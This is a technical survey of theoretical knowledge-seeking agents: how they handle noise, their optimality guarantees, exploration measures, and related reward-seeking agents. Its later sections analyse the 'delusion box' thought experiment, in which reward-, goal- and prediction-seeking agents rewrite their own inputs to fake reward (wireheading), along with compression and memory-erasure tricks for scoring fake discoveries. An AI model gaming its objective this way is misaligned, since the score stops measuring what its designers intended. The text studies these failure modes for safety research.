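Discovering that a source is random adds only a limited amount of surprise. The mixture gives any sequence of observations at least $w(\mu)$ times the probability that the true hypothesis $\mu$ gives it, where $w(\mu)$ is the agent's starting belief in $\mu$. The logarithm turns this factor into a difference, so the agent's total surprise is at most $\log_2(1/w(\mu))$ bits more than if it had known the truth from the start. If the agent starts with a belief of one in a thousand that the die is fair, its extra surprise is at most about 10 bits, however often it throws the die.

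The value of a throw to KL-KSA has a similar limit. If the agent assigns total probability $\varepsilon$ to tapes and jammed dice, the noise term is at least $3(1-\varepsilon)$ bits. Subtracting this from the forecast's entropy, which is at most 3 bits, leaves a value of at most $3\varepsilon$ bits. The agent therefore has less reason to throw the die as $\varepsilon$ falls.

Having a fair-die hypothesis in the class does not guarantee that $\varepsilon$ will fall. Suppose the agent puts half its belief in a fair die and spreads the other half evenly over all billion tapes for ten throws. No sequence of results can change that split, because the surviving tapes gain exactly the weight that the eliminated ones lose, and every throw is worth 1.5 bits. An agent with this prior would throw the die ten times first and turn to the lamp only if it had steps left. With an endless run of throws, however,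 a class whose hypotheses can be listed one by one, as the computable ones can, cannot include every possible tape. A truly random sequence differs from every tape on the list with probability 1, and the share of belief in the tapes then shrinks towards zero.

Orseau et al. treat the general case, in which the class contains all stochastic computable environments and the prior is based on Solomonoff's. They show that KL-KSA "does not consider noise to be information". They also report that, in various toy experiments, the agent behaved as they expected from the theory.

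### The noise source in the maze

Aslanides ran all three agents in what he believed was the first empirical comparison of them. His "Hooked on noise" test takes place in a maze on a ten-by-ten grid. A tile next to the agent's starting tile produces uniformly random observations, drawn from an alphabet so large that each observation is less probable than anything the agent expects to find by exploring.

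The agents planned six steps ahead, using 600 simulated futures per move. Aslanides averaged the results over 50 runs, with a standard run length of 200 steps, and measured the share of reachable tiles that each agent visited. Shannon-KSA and Square-KSA stopped exploring and watched the noise, while KL-KSA explored the maze normally. Aslanides plots the results, and the curves for Shannon-KSA and Square-KSA are so similar that one hides the other. Aslanides calls KL-KSA's final score "respectable" without giving a number.

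Aslanides built the tile to trap the entropy-seekers, so their failure mainly confirms that the approximate planner behaves as the theory predicts. The test is also easy for KL-KSA. By his account, watching the tile does not change the entropy of KL-KSA's beliefs, so KL-KSA is in the same position as the agent that already knows the die is fair. The experiment does not show how KL-KSA would do if it had to learn that the tile was random.

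A second experiment has no noise tile, so the only randomness comes from a dispenser, which pays out a reward with probability 0.75 whenever the agent is on its tile. Aslanides tried two models of the maze. In the location model, the agent knows the layout and the payout rate but not which tile holds the dispenser. In the tile-by-tile model, it has to learn separately what is on each tile. The table gives the mean and standard deviation, over 50 runs, of the percentage of reachable tiles visited after 200 steps.

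| Agent | Location model | Tile-by-tile model |
|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Square-KSA | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon-KSA | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

In the location model, once the agent receives its first payout, it knows where the dispenser is and has nothing else to learn. The dispenser's noise is weak, with an entropy of about 0.81 bits per step, but the rest of the maze has none, so Shannon-KSA and Square-KSA stay on its tile. KL-KSA now values all actions equally and wanders at random, which takes it to some tiles it has not seen. Part of its 11-point lead therefore comes from random tie-breaking, not curiosity. The lead is also only a little over twice its standard error, because the results vary so much with how early the agent happens to find the dispenser.

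With the tile-by-tile model, finding the dispenser gives KL-KSA no information about the other tiles, so it still has reason to visit them. It had covered more than 90% of the maze after 100 steps.

Noise explains only part of Shannon-KSA's low score in this model. The planner needs to know the range of possible scores to scale them, but Shannon-KSA's score has no upper limit, so the programmer has to guess one. For example, after 30 visits to an empty tile, the model gives a payout there a probability of at most 1/32, and Shannon-KSA would score at least 5 bits for seeing one. If the guess is too low, Aslanides argues, the agent keeps chasing ever less likely events. If it is too high, the scaled scores are so small that the planner can hardly tell good plans from bad ones. Square-KSA avoids this problem because its score is bounded, so the 12-point gap between Square-KSA and KL-KSA is better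 evidence about the effect of noise.

One of Aslanides's results remains unexplained. The dispenser was the only source of both noise and reward, so the entropy-seekers collected rewards by accident, and they collected more than an AIXI-like agent with the same prior and planner. In theory, the AIXI-like agent, which maximises expected reward, should do at least as well on average as any other agent with the same beliefs, provided it plans well enough. Giving its planner 2,000 simulated futures per move, far more than the entropy-seekers had, made little difference. Aslanides thought a bug in the planner implausible, because the agents differ by one line of code. The experiments are therefore best read as illustrations of the theory, and small differences between the scores should not carry much weight.

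### Information that nobody needs

KL-KSA is indifferent to noise, but it can still prefer trivial facts to important ones because it values information only by the number of bits. Suppose one wall of a room carries a hundred randomly chosen letters that will never change, and the agent can read one per step. Each letter gives it $\log_2 26 \approx 4.7$ bits. A single test elsewhere in the room would show whether the only bridge off the island is safe, which gives 1 bit if the agent thinks the two answers are equally likely. A KL-KSA that prefers earlier gains reads all hundred letters before it tests the bridge, unless knowing about the bridge would lead to something more informative.

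*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes one run of KL-KSA in a maze with the tile-by-tile model. The agent found the reward dispenser within the first 36 steps. At step 172 it was ignoring the dispenser and exploring elsewhere, as its designers intended. By step 440 it had discovered over 90% of the maze and was still gaining information from tiles it had already visited. The model treats every tile's reward rate as unknown, so each further visit to an empty tile makes the agent slightly more certain that the tile gives no reward.

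Information of this kind becomes scarcer but does not run out after any fixed number of observations. Suppose a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The first flip has an entropy of 1 bit, of which about 0.72 bits is noise on average, so it is worth about 0.28 bits to KL-KSA. After a hundred flips, the next one is worth about 0.007 bits. KL-KSA will then leave the coin for almost anything else it could learn, but if everything else is settled, it will keep flipping to refine its estimate of the bias.

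Live static is noise, but a recording of static is the same each time it plays, so a knowledge-seeking agent can learn from it. An agent with a separate hypothesis for each possible recording will watch the tape once, gaining information from every frame, and then lose interest. Another agent could use a single hypothesis, under which the pictures are random on the first viewing and identical afterwards. It would gain no information from watching, because no picture could change its belief in that hypothesis. Given the same pictures, both agents could predict the second showing equally well.

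## Does a knowledge-seeking agent end up knowing its world?

An agent that values information and ignores noise could still stop learning too soon, as AIXI does when it stops exploring the corridor. Under certain conditions, knowledge-seeking agents provably keep learning until they can predict the result of anything they could still do. This guarantee doesn't cover what they missed along the way. In October 2026, three researchers at Stanford showed that some measures of knowledge lead an agent to miss a lot.

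### Two standards of success

Theorists judge such an agent against an informed rival, which has the same utility function but knows the true environment $\mu$ from the start. Let $V^\pi(h)$ be the utility that policy $\pi$ will collect on average in $\mu$ after history $h$, and let $V^*(h)$ be the most that any policy could collect from there. The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, with probability 1, its shortfall vanishes as the history $h_t$ grows:

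$$V^*(h_t) - V^\pi(h_t) \;\to\; 0.$$

It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if this shortfall, averaged over all steps so far, goes to zero. Suppose an agent acts perfectly except for a serious blunder at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. After 1,024 steps it has blundered 11 times, so its average shortfall is about 1% of the worst possible and keeps shrinking. It meets the weak standard, but the blunders never stop, so it fails the strong one.

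Both standards compare the agent only with the best that any agent could do from the history it has reached, so an agent that has broken its only instrument or walked into a trap can still be optimal afterwards.

### Why a deterministic world runs out of surprises

Leike and Hutter report that Shannon-KSA and KL-KSA are strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments, where the two agents coincide. Orseau had already proved this for the 2011 agent with some horizons.

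Like the corridor argument, the proof relies on the fact that belief in a true deterministic hypothesis never falls. Each observation divides that belief by the probability that the mixture gave to the observation. If no possible result of an experiment had a probability above 1/2, belief in the truth at least doubles. An agent that starts with a belief of one in a thousand in the truth can run at most nine such experiments, since a tenth doubling would take the belief above 1. The same reasoning limits how often the agent can be even slightly unsure, since it can run fewer than 14,000 experiments in which every result had a probability below 99.95%.

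Shannon-KSA always picks the plan with the most uncertain result, so once the results of the plans it picks are nearly certain, those of all other plans must be too. Each plan then has one result that the agent expects with a probability above, say, 99.95%. That must be the real result, because the true hypothesis alone gives the real result a probability of at least 0.1%, while all the other results together have less than 0.05%.

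This argument needs an agent that carries out its plans, so it fails for one whose moving deadline lets it put off reading forever.

### Predicting the results of actions it never takes

In a random world, the agent's belief in the truth can fall, because an unlucky run of observations may favour a false hypothesis. But the probability that this belief ever drops to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1%.

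Orseau et al. show that in such worlds KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. The core of the argument is one inequality. For a plan $\pi$, let $\nu^\pi$ be the forecast that hypothesis $\nu$ gives for everything that would follow, and let $\xi^\pi$ be the mixture's forecast. As with a single observation, the expected information gain from the plan is the sum of the divergences $\mathrm{KL}(\nu^\pi \,\|\, \xi^\pi)$, each weighted by the agent's belief in $\nu$. No term in this sum is negative, so the true hypothesis's term cannot exceed the whole sum. The sum in turn cannot exceed $G(h)$, the expected gain from the best plan available. Dividing by the belief in the truth gives

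$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu^\pi \,\|\, \xi^\pi) \;\le\; \frac{G(h)}{w(\mu \mid h)} \qquad \text{for every plan } \pi.$$

The left side measures the error in the agent's forecast for plan $\pi$, including plans it has never tried. KL-KSA follows the best plan and can gain only a finite amount of information, so $G(h)$ goes to zero. The belief in the denominator stays above some positive number with probability 1, so the error goes to zero for all plans at once. For example, if the best plan offers 0.0001 bits and the agent gives the truth a probability of 1/4, the divergence is at most 0.0004 bits. The probability the agent assigns to any event under any plan is then within about 1.2 percentage points of the true probability.

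The argument requires that the true environment is in the class, that a best plan exists, and that the total information available is finite. The universal prior alone does not guarantee this last condition. The theorem is about a limit, so it does not establish a time by which the agent's forecasts will be good.

### Hypotheses that no experiment removes

An agent can forecast well without identifying the true hypothesis. Some false hypotheses predict the same observations as the true one whatever the agent does. Others differ from it so slightly that no finite amount of evidence rules them out. For example, a long run of flips may strongly favour a fair coin over one with a bias of 0.501, but it cannot refute the second. A hypothesis under which the world changes at step one billion makes the same predictions as the true one until then.

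A rival can also differ from the truth only about something the agent can no longer test. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives a small example with four possible worlds, which differ in two hidden bits. The agent's first action reveals one bit of its choice, and every later observation is zero. The agent never learns the other bit, but it can predict every later observation, so it satisfies the theorem about KL-KSA.

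### A test that counts missed chances

To count such losses, Viteri and colleagues compare policies from the very beginning. They ask whether someone who holds only the record of one policy could forge the record that another policy would have produced in the same world. The forger may use random numbers and knows both policies, but does not know which world is the true one. The same forging rule must work in every world. If $A_\nu$ and $B_\nu$ are the distributions of the two records in world $\nu$, and $G$ is a forging rule, the error is

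$$\delta(A, B) = \inf_G \, \sup_\nu \; d\big(G A_\nu,\, B_\nu\big),$$

where $d$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the forged and genuine records give to any event. Policy $A$ explores at least as well as $B$ if, for a record of $B$ of any fixed length, a long enough record of $A$ makes this error as small as one likes. If $B$ does not explore at least as well as $A$ in return, then $A$ *strictly dominates* $B$. A policy explores *completely* if it does at least as well as every other. In the two-bit example no policy does, because a policy that reads the first bit with probability $s$ is left with an error of $(1-s)/2$ for the first bit and $s/2$ for the second.

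The main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once, after an unknown delay, or never. The agent's first action permanently selects one of two modes. *Inspect* reveals at once whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark. *Play* first shows a random label unrelated to the alarm. After that, the display shows a digit that depends on the button the agent presses and a colour that depends on a coin flip. The agent knows this rule, so it learns nothing from the display. In both modes, the agent observes at each tick whether the alarm rings.

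An inspecting agent's record is enough to simulate a playing agent's record. The simulation follows the playing agent's rule for pressing buttons, flips coins for the colours and copies the alarm observations. A playing agent's record is not enough to simulate an inspecting agent's. However long a playing agent has gone without hearing the alarm, it may still ring later or may never ring, and any rule for guessing the inspector's answer will be wrong at least half the time in one of those worlds. The error is therefore 1/2, and inspecting strictly dominates playing.

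### What Shannon, Square and information rewards choose

The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the alarm never rings, 1/4 that it rings at the first alarm tick, 1/8 at the second, and so on. Under any discount, every optimal policy plays, both for Shannon-KSA and for the version of Square-KSA that scores each step.

Shannon-KSA expects 2 bits from the first observation in either mode, because there are four equally likely labels. After that, each display tick gives it 1 bit in play mode and nothing in inspect mode. Skipping the question also increases the information it gets from the first alarm tick from an average of 0.5 bits to 0.81 bits, because the answer would have made the alarm easier to predict. Researchers already knew that noise attracts these agents. The new result is that no optimal policy escapes it in this environment, however patient the agent is.

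Information gain does better. The table gives the expected information, in bits, that an agent has gathered about when or whether the alarm rings.

| Mode | After startup | After 1 alarm tick | After 2 | After 3 | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 2 |
| Play | 0 | 0.811 | 1.299 | 1.592 | 2 |

With any discount or finite deadline, KL-KSA inspects, and so does an agent with the *Brier* reward, the sum of the squared changes in its beliefs. But if either agent adds up its gains forever without a discount, both modes are worth the same (2 bits for KL-KSA, 2/3 for the Brier reward), so it is indifferent and may well play.

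How serious this tie is depends on whether the worst case or the average matters. After ten silent ticks, a playing agent is about 99.9% sure that the alarm will never ring, and averaged over its prior it will almost always be right. The test of Viteri and colleagues still gives it an error of 1/2, because at any moment there are worlds where the alarm will ring later and the agent is confidently wrong. Someone who trusts the prior can reasonably disregard that error. By the average measure, even Shannon-KSA learns the answer in this environment, though later than it could have. It does worse in the lamp and die example, where it never looks at the lamp.

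### Three bits that pay more than four

The 2013 paper on KL-KSA also considered two other measures of how far beliefs move. The *absolute* reward adds up the absolute changes in the agent's beliefs, and the *Hellinger* reward adds up the squared changes in the square roots of those beliefs. Viteri and colleagues tested them in a world with four hidden bits, which gives sixteen equally likely hypotheses. One opening action reveals all four bits at once, while the other reveals three of them, one per step, and never the fourth.

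| Reward, undiscounted total | Four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3.00 |

When the agent learns one bit, half of the surviving hypotheses double their weight and the other half fall to zero. This moves half of its belief, and the absolute reward counts both the losses and the gains, so each of the three steps gives a reward of 1. Revealing everything at once moves 15/16 of the belief and gives a reward of 15/8. No single observation can give more than 2, however many bits it carries, so an agent that maximizes this reward should learn in small steps. The Hellinger reward has the same defect, and with either reward the agent chooses the three bits whenever the discount factor is at least 0.9.

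On the alarm, however, both choose to inspect even without a discount, while information gain produces a tie. Neither kind of reward is better in every environment, but only the information and Brier rewards add up to the same total regardless of how the evidence arrives.

### When gathering the most information is enough

Viteri and colleagues prove that if the class of worlds is finite, every world has a positive starting weight, and there are finitely many actions and observations, then strictly better exploration earns a strictly higher undiscounted total of information gain or of the Brier reward. If some policy explores completely, the policies that maximise the total are exactly those that explore completely. The theorem covers any reward whose total equals the change in a continuous, strictly convex function of the agent's beliefs.

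The proof uses the average error to bound the worst-case error. If the least likely world has weight $a$, a forging rule with an average error of $\varepsilon$ has an error of at most $\varepsilon/a$ in any world. For example, with a million equally likely worlds, an average error of one in a billion means an error of at most one in a thousand in any world. An infinite class has no smallest weight, so the alarm can leave an average error near zero and a worst-case error of 1/2.

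The guarantee extends to some infinite classes that contain the limits of their own sequences of worlds. The alarm class does not meet this condition, because as the delay grows, its worlds approach a world outside the class, where inspection reveals that the alarm will ring but it never does. The class of all computable environments also fails the condition, since a sequence of computable environments can approach an incomputable one. The guarantee therefore does not cover universal knowledge-seeking agents.

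Dropping the discount is also essential. Suppose one opening action reveals three bits now and nothing afterwards, while another reveals the same three bits and a fourth, all after 100 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, KL-KSA values the second action at about 1.5 bits, so it chooses the first and never learns the fourth bit. Without a discount, though, an agent can be indifferent to losing evidence when the class is infinite.

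These results are consistent with the theorem that KL-KSA learns to predict the outcomes of actions it does not take. That theorem starts from the history the agent has reached, and the agent with three bits can predict everything it could still observe. It can no longer reproduce the experiment it passed up as its opening action. The theorem also applies to one true world at a time, whereas the alarm test requires the same accuracy in every possible world by one deadline.

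Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rises with every strict improvement in exploration in any class. It is computed from a weighted sum of forging errors, which measure how badly a policy's record reproduces each experiment on an endless list. No algorithm can evaluate the score for every computable policy. They tried a version for short plans on 22 classes of four or eight worlds, optimising over three steps and testing on four-step experiments. Minimising the average forging error beat the Brier reward in 18 classes, tied in two and lost in two. The practical advantage is unproven, because they designed that comparison after looking at the cases and an earlier benchmark had produced no wins over Brier.

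### How nearly can a computer find the answer?

All these theorems concern an agent that plans perfectly. Leike and Hutter ask how close a program could come to that. A program can run all candidate environments in parallel to get ever better estimates of the mixture, and from those, of each action's value to a knowledge-seeker with a finite lifetime. But if two actions have exactly the same value, their estimates can keep overtaking each other, and the program may never settle on one. A program that accepts any action within a small margin of the best can keep its current choice unless the other action's estimate leads by more than the margin, so it eventually stops switching.

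That is why near-optimal versions of Shannon-KSA and KL-KSA are limit computable. For the exact agents, Leike and Hutter proved only that a program could settle on the right action if it had an oracle for the halting problem, which can tell whether any given program ever stops. They expect that nobody can improve on this result.

### Lending curiosity to a reward-seeker

The inequality behind KL-KSA's forecasts is also useful to an agent that wants reward. If even the most informative plan offers almost no information, the agent's forecasts for all plans are nearly right, so it can trust the plan that looks most rewarding. Lattimore, in *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, built BayesExp on this principle, so the agent seeks knowledge only when it could still expect to learn more than a threshold $\varepsilon_t$. Each exploration phase lasts $H_t$ steps, long enough to contain all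 but a fraction $\varepsilon_t$ of the discount weight. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a threshold of 0.01, that is 459 steps. Between phases, the agent checks after every step whether to explore again.

Exploration takes up a vanishing share of the agent's time because there is only so much information to gain. If the prior has an entropy of 20 bits and the threshold stays at 0.01 bits, the agent expects to start at most 2,000 phases, or about 918,000 exploratory steps. That is under 1% of a run of 100 million steps. The forecasts become perfect only if the threshold shrinks, so the designer must lower it slowly enough that $H_t/(t\varepsilon_t)$ still goes to zero.

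BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, provided that the agent's effective horizon grows more slowly than its age. A fixed discount factor satisfies this condition. Leike and Hutter note that without it, no policy is weakly asymptotically optimal. They doubt that BayesExp is limit computable but prove that a variant with near-optimal planning is limit computable and has the same optimality guarantee.

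BayesExp does not meet the strong standard because it ignores reward for a whole phase whenever it explores. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced Inq, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, which was the first agent proved strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments with random observations. No deterministic policy can achieve this, so Inq explores at random. For example, an agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ explores less and less often but never stops.

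An *expedition* of length $m$ is the $m$-step plan with the highest expected information gain, and Inq considers expeditions of every length. At each step, for each expedition that could have begun within the last $m$ steps, Inq takes the expedition's next action with probability proportional to its expected information gain, capped at $1/(m^2(m+1))$. Otherwise it acts like AIXI. Because there is only a finite amount of information to gain, the probability of exploring goes to zero, and so does the reward lost to exploring. Because every expedition keeps some probability of being followed while its expected information gain is positive, the agent's predictions become accurate for every plan. The proof requires a prior with finite entropy and a bounded horizon.

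The cap makes long expeditions very rare. Inq takes each step of a ten-step expedition with a probability of at most 1 in 1,100. Unless other expeditions or its pursuit of reward lead it to the same actions, its chance of completing all ten steps is less than one in $10^{30}$. Cohen and colleagues accept this because the expected reward of an agent that committed to whole expeditions would collapse repeatedly. They also ran Inq in grid worlds alongside weakly optimal agents, though no finite run can test a guarantee about the limit.

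### What information is worth when speed matters

For finite problems, theorists can measure speed by *regret*, the total reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the environment from the start. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) applies this measure to agents that add expected information gain to expected reward, as the neuroscience theory of active inference proposes. It compares these agents with Bayes-UCBVI, an established algorithm that gives each action a bonus for uncertainty about its value. This bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of visits.

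Information gain shrinks too fast to serve as such a bonus. Between the 100th and the 10,000th flip of a coin of unknown bias, the information in the next flip falls by a factor of 100, but the typical error in the agent's estimate falls only by a factor of 10, from about 0.05 to 0.005. An agent that gives information a fixed weight therefore underrates how wrong it may still be. In one problem with four states and two actions, such an agent has at least a 1 in 24 chance of trying the best action only a limited number of times, however long it runs. Its regret then grows in proportion to time. This is consistent with the theorem about Inq, because Inq never stops exploring at random, whereas these agents always take the action with the highest score.

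Taking the square root of the information gain and multiplying it by the range of possible future rewards fixes the fault. Regret then grows only with the square root of time, apart from logarithmic factors. The guarantee is still worse than the one for Bayes-UCBVI by a factor of the square root of the number of states an action can lead to, because the corrected bonus covers everything the agent does not know about an action's results, while a fixed reward depends on only part of that. These are upper limits on regret, so the information-seeker may do better in practice than its guarantee.

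The ranking changes if an adversary chooses a new reward function before each episode after seeing the agent's data. Bayes-UCBVI's bonus is reliable for any reward function fixed in advance, but not for one chosen to exploit what the agent has seen, and its regret can then grow almost in proportion to the number of episodes. The repaired information bonus does not depend on the reward, so it is valid for every reward function. Kandemir and Çelikok show that its regret still grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, up to logarithmic factors. On some problems this regret includes a further factor of the square root of the number of states, which no agent can avoid if it does not treat past goals as evidence about the world.

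## Would a knowledge-seeking agent deceive itself by controlling its own inputs?

The guarantees so far concern agents whose observations come from the world. An agent that could rewrite its observations before receiving them might do well by its own standard while learning nothing. Similarly, in 1954 Olds and Milner gave rats a lever that sent a current to the reward centre of their brains, and in later experiments rats chose the current over food to the point of starvation. Researchers call this *wireheading*, and Ring and Orseau built a thought experiment to find out which ideal agents would do it.

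### The delusion box

The *delusion box* sits between the agent and the rest of the world, which Ring and Orseau call the inner environment. Every action has two parts, $a = (d, a^e)$. The inner environment receives $a^e$ and returns an observation $o^e$. The box then runs the program $d$ on $o^e$, and the agent receives only the output, $o = d(o^e)$.

At the start, the box runs a program that passes observations through unchanged. The inner environment does not receive $d$, so it cannot react to the agent's choice of program. The agent has to discover by experiment that its actions have two parts. The box represents any shortcut to a high score that the agent's designers did not intend, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers reward.

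Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to be as sure of the delusion box as each argument requires. This may not hold for a reward-seeker like AIXI, which may stop exploring before it finds the box. The arguments therefore describe what agents do once they are convinced that the box exists.

### Three agents that use the box

For the reward-seeking agent, let $P$ be its belief that the box exists, and let rewards run from 0 to 1. If it programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step, it expects at least $P$ per step, even if it would get nothing in worlds without a box. If it leaves the box alone, it expects an average reward of $\bar r$ in worlds with a box, and at most 1 in worlds without one. It will certainly use the box when

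$$P > P\,\bar r + (1-P), \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that earns 0.5 honestly needs to be about 67% sure that the box exists, and one that earns 0.9 about 91% sure. These thresholds are conservative because they combine the worst case for trying the box with the best case for ignoring it. If worlds without a box gave the same reward $\bar r$ whatever program the agent sent, any nonzero probability that the box exists would be enough.

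The goal-seeking agent judges whether it has reached its goal only by its observations, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. Suppose the goal is to see the view from a mountain top and the climb takes ten steps. The box can display the view in one step. The agent compares $P \times 2^{-1}$ with $2^{-10}$, where $P$ is the probability it gives the box, and uses the box if $P$ is above 1/512. If climbing took no longer than using the box, the agent would have no reason to use it.

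The prediction-seeking agent favors observations that are easy to predict, and Ring and Orseau argue that it will use the box to get them. Their argument counts errors. A Solomonoff predictor makes roughly $-\log_2 w$ errors in a world with prior weight $w$. If the true world has a prior weight of $2^{-1000}$, learning it takes about 1,000 errors. If all worlds with a box have a combined weight of $2^{-20}$, the agent needs only about 20 errors to learn that it has one. It then programs the box to print a constant and avoids the remaining errors. The box would offer no advantage if the agent already predicted the inner environment perfectly.

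The reward-seeker can set its reward to 1 and leave its other inputs unchanged, so it still observes the world. The other two agents have to overwrite their observations, so they can no longer see the world. Ring and Orseau think this second case is closer to human drug use.

### Why the knowledge-seeker has no use for it

Suppose the inner environment contains a hidden number that is equally likely to be any integer from 1 to 8, and the agent is sure that the box works. If it programs the box to print 5, all eight hypotheses predict a 5, so the observation rules out none of them. The 2011 knowledge-seeker, whose score is minus the probability of what it sees, gets −1. If it leaves the box alone, it sees the real number, rules out seven hypotheses and gets −1/8.

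Ring and Orseau make the same argument for the general case. A program that replaces observations with the agent's own inventions gives the same result in every world that contains a box, so it can only rule out worlds without one. Observing the inner environment distinguishes between worlds that have a box, so the agent learns more by leaving its observations unaltered.

Orseau told Muehlhauser that knowledge "cannot be faked by manipulating the environment", because the agent already knows whatever it would put there. He added, though he was not completely sure, that knowledge-seeking may be the only non-trivial goal with this property.

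For KL-KSA, which Ring and Orseau's paper predates, a standard result in information theory called the *data-processing inequality* gives a cleaner argument. What follows is a reconstruction, not a derivation from their paper. Let $W$ be the true hypothesis, $X$ the inner environment's observation and $Y = d(X)$ what the box passes on. The expected information gain from seeing $X$ is the mutual information $I(W;X)$, and the information in the pair can be divided in two ways:

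$$I(W;X,Y) \;=\; I(W;X) + I(W;Y \mid X) \;=\; I(W;Y) + I(W;X \mid Y).$$

Anyone who has seen $X$ can run the program and work out $Y$, so $I(W;Y\mid X) = 0$. The last term is never negative. It follows that

$$I(W;Y) \le I(W;X).$$

The shortfall, $I(W;X\mid Y)$, is the information the box destroyed. The inequality still holds if the program tosses coins, because the outcomes don't depend on which hypothesis is true.

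The argument extends to whole plans. An agent that leaves the box alone can simulate any box program and choose the same inner actions as an agent that uses the box. The inner environment receives the same actions in both cases, so it responds in the same way. At every step, the agent that leaves the box alone has gathered at least as much information, so using the box is never better, for any finite deadline or any discount that favours earlier gains.

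The table applies this to the hidden number, giving each agent's expected score in bits the first time it runs a program and on every later run. Ring and Orseau's box runs ordinary programs and has no source of randomness, so the last row needs a different box.

| Box program | Shannon-KSA, first run | Shannon-KSA, later runs | KL-KSA, first run | KL-KSA, later runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the number through | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
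| Swap the numbers by a fixed code | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Report only odd or even | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always print 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Print the throw of a fair die | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

### Where the argument can fail

The agent has reason to avoid the box only once it knows what the box does. Until then, the box is another part of the world to investigate. If the agent thinks the box is equally likely to work or not, one well-chosen test gives it 1 bit of information, so it will experiment with the box for a while. Ring and Orseau allow for this by stating only that the agent "will not consistently use" the box.

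The argument also assumes that the world does not react to the program. If running a certain program opened the door to a library, a knowledge-seeker would run it. Altering one's inputs can still be useful under the inequality. A microscope alters what reaches the eye and increases what the viewer learns, because it acts before the eye discards the fine detail. In the thought experiment, however, the inner environment has already reduced its answer to something the agent can receive in full.

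Entering the box is never better, but it can be equally good. The table shows one harmless tie, a fixed code, which loses no information. The 2011 agent's moving deadline allows a more harmful tie, because the agent can put off reading a last fact forever. Unless a discount favours earlier gains, it could spend all that time in the box without violating its own standard. Once there is nothing left to learn about a finite class of hypotheses, every action is worth zero and the agent has no reason to avoid the box.

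Ring and Orseau's conclusion is also stronger than their argument. They conclude that the agent will not deceive itself, but argue only that it "will not consistently use" the box. Their argument, which is not a complete proof, concerns the optimal *non-learning* agent. This agent plans with full knowledge of the true environment but is scored as if it still had to learn it, so it always knows where to find the most informative observations. They expect the learning agent to converge to the same behaviour, and Orseau's later proof supports this for some horizons in deterministic worlds. The data-processing argument fills part of the gap between their argument and their conclusion, since it applies to an agent that is still learning about the inner environment, provided it already understands the box.

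### Can an agent arrange its own surprises?

Orseau's explanation depends on the agent knowing what it would insert, but an agent can insert inputs it doesn't know in advance, for example by shuffling a pack of cards and then turning them over. A well-shuffled pack has about 226 bits of entropy, and Shannon-KSA would score all of those bits after every shuffle.

In the last row of the table, the box is a noise source of this kind. Hibbard (2014) states in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the knowledge-seeker may prefer the real environment if the box cannot generate all observations with equal probability and the agent cannot predict the environment. If the box can generate all observations with equal probability, no source in the world can offer Shannon-KSA more entropy per step, so it has no reason to look outside again.

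Whether that counts as self-delusion depends on how the term is defined. Orseau accepted it for an agent addicted to static, though such an agent holds no false belief, since it may know that the die is fair. The reward-seeker in the box is not mistaken either, because it knows that it wrote the program that prints its reward. In both cases the score no longer measures what the designer wanted it to measure, and in that sense Shannon-KSA deludes itself as much as the reward-seeker does.

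KL-KSA ignores shuffled cards if its hypothesis class includes the hypothesis that shuffling is random. With only deterministic hypotheses, it would count every new order of the cards as a discovery, as it would with rolls of a die. The claim that knowledge cannot be faked therefore holds only if the class includes hypotheses that allow for chance.

An agent with limited computing power has another way to surprise itself. Looks's *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* describes a thought experiment by Steve Rayhawk about Schmidhuber's curious learner, which earns reward by finding shorter descriptions of its data. The agent runs a random-number generator from an $n$-bit seed that it has not looked at, and records $2^n$ bits of output, or about a million bits for a 20-bit seed. The output looks random, so the agent stores it in full. Then it reads the seed and can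 compress the million bits to those 20 bits plus the short generator program. It earns a large reward without learning anything of interest, and it can repeat this with a longer seed.

Looks shows that the trick fails against an agent that has no penalty for computing time. Such an agent can try every seed against the start of the sequence, so it needs only about $n$ bits to describe the output even before it reads the seed. If there is a penalty but it grows only logarithmically with computing time, the agent gains at most about $\log n$ bits, or roughly 4 bits for the 20-bit seed. A universal knowledge-seeker has no such penalty, so it learns the seed from the early output, gains no more than the seed's own $n$ bits, and finds nothing new when it reads the seed. Any system that could actually run has limited computing power, so the result of a long calculation can surprise it as much as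 a fact about the world. Looks proposes giving some kinds of data more weight than others, so that the agent gains nothing by compressing a generator's output, but then somebody has to decide what is worth knowing.

### Forgetting and false memories

An agent could also try to score the same discovery twice. The standard theory excludes this because it treats the history as a perfect record that nothing can erase. But suppose an agent could erase its memory of whether a lamp was on, and then look again. As with any relearning, this gains nothing for an agent scored on the fall in its uncertainty. If the designer scores only observations, however, and the erasure happens between them, ten rounds of forgetting and looking would score 10 bits for 1 bit of knowledge. The whole-history version of the 2011 agent avoids this problem because it counts only how much it will know at one future moment.

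*Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) drops the assumption that the agent has a perfect record of its past. In its model, the environment gives the agent its entire memory at every step and may change it. The agent does not suspect this, but it can work out what it would have done given the recorded observations. If the recorded actions differ, the record has been altered.

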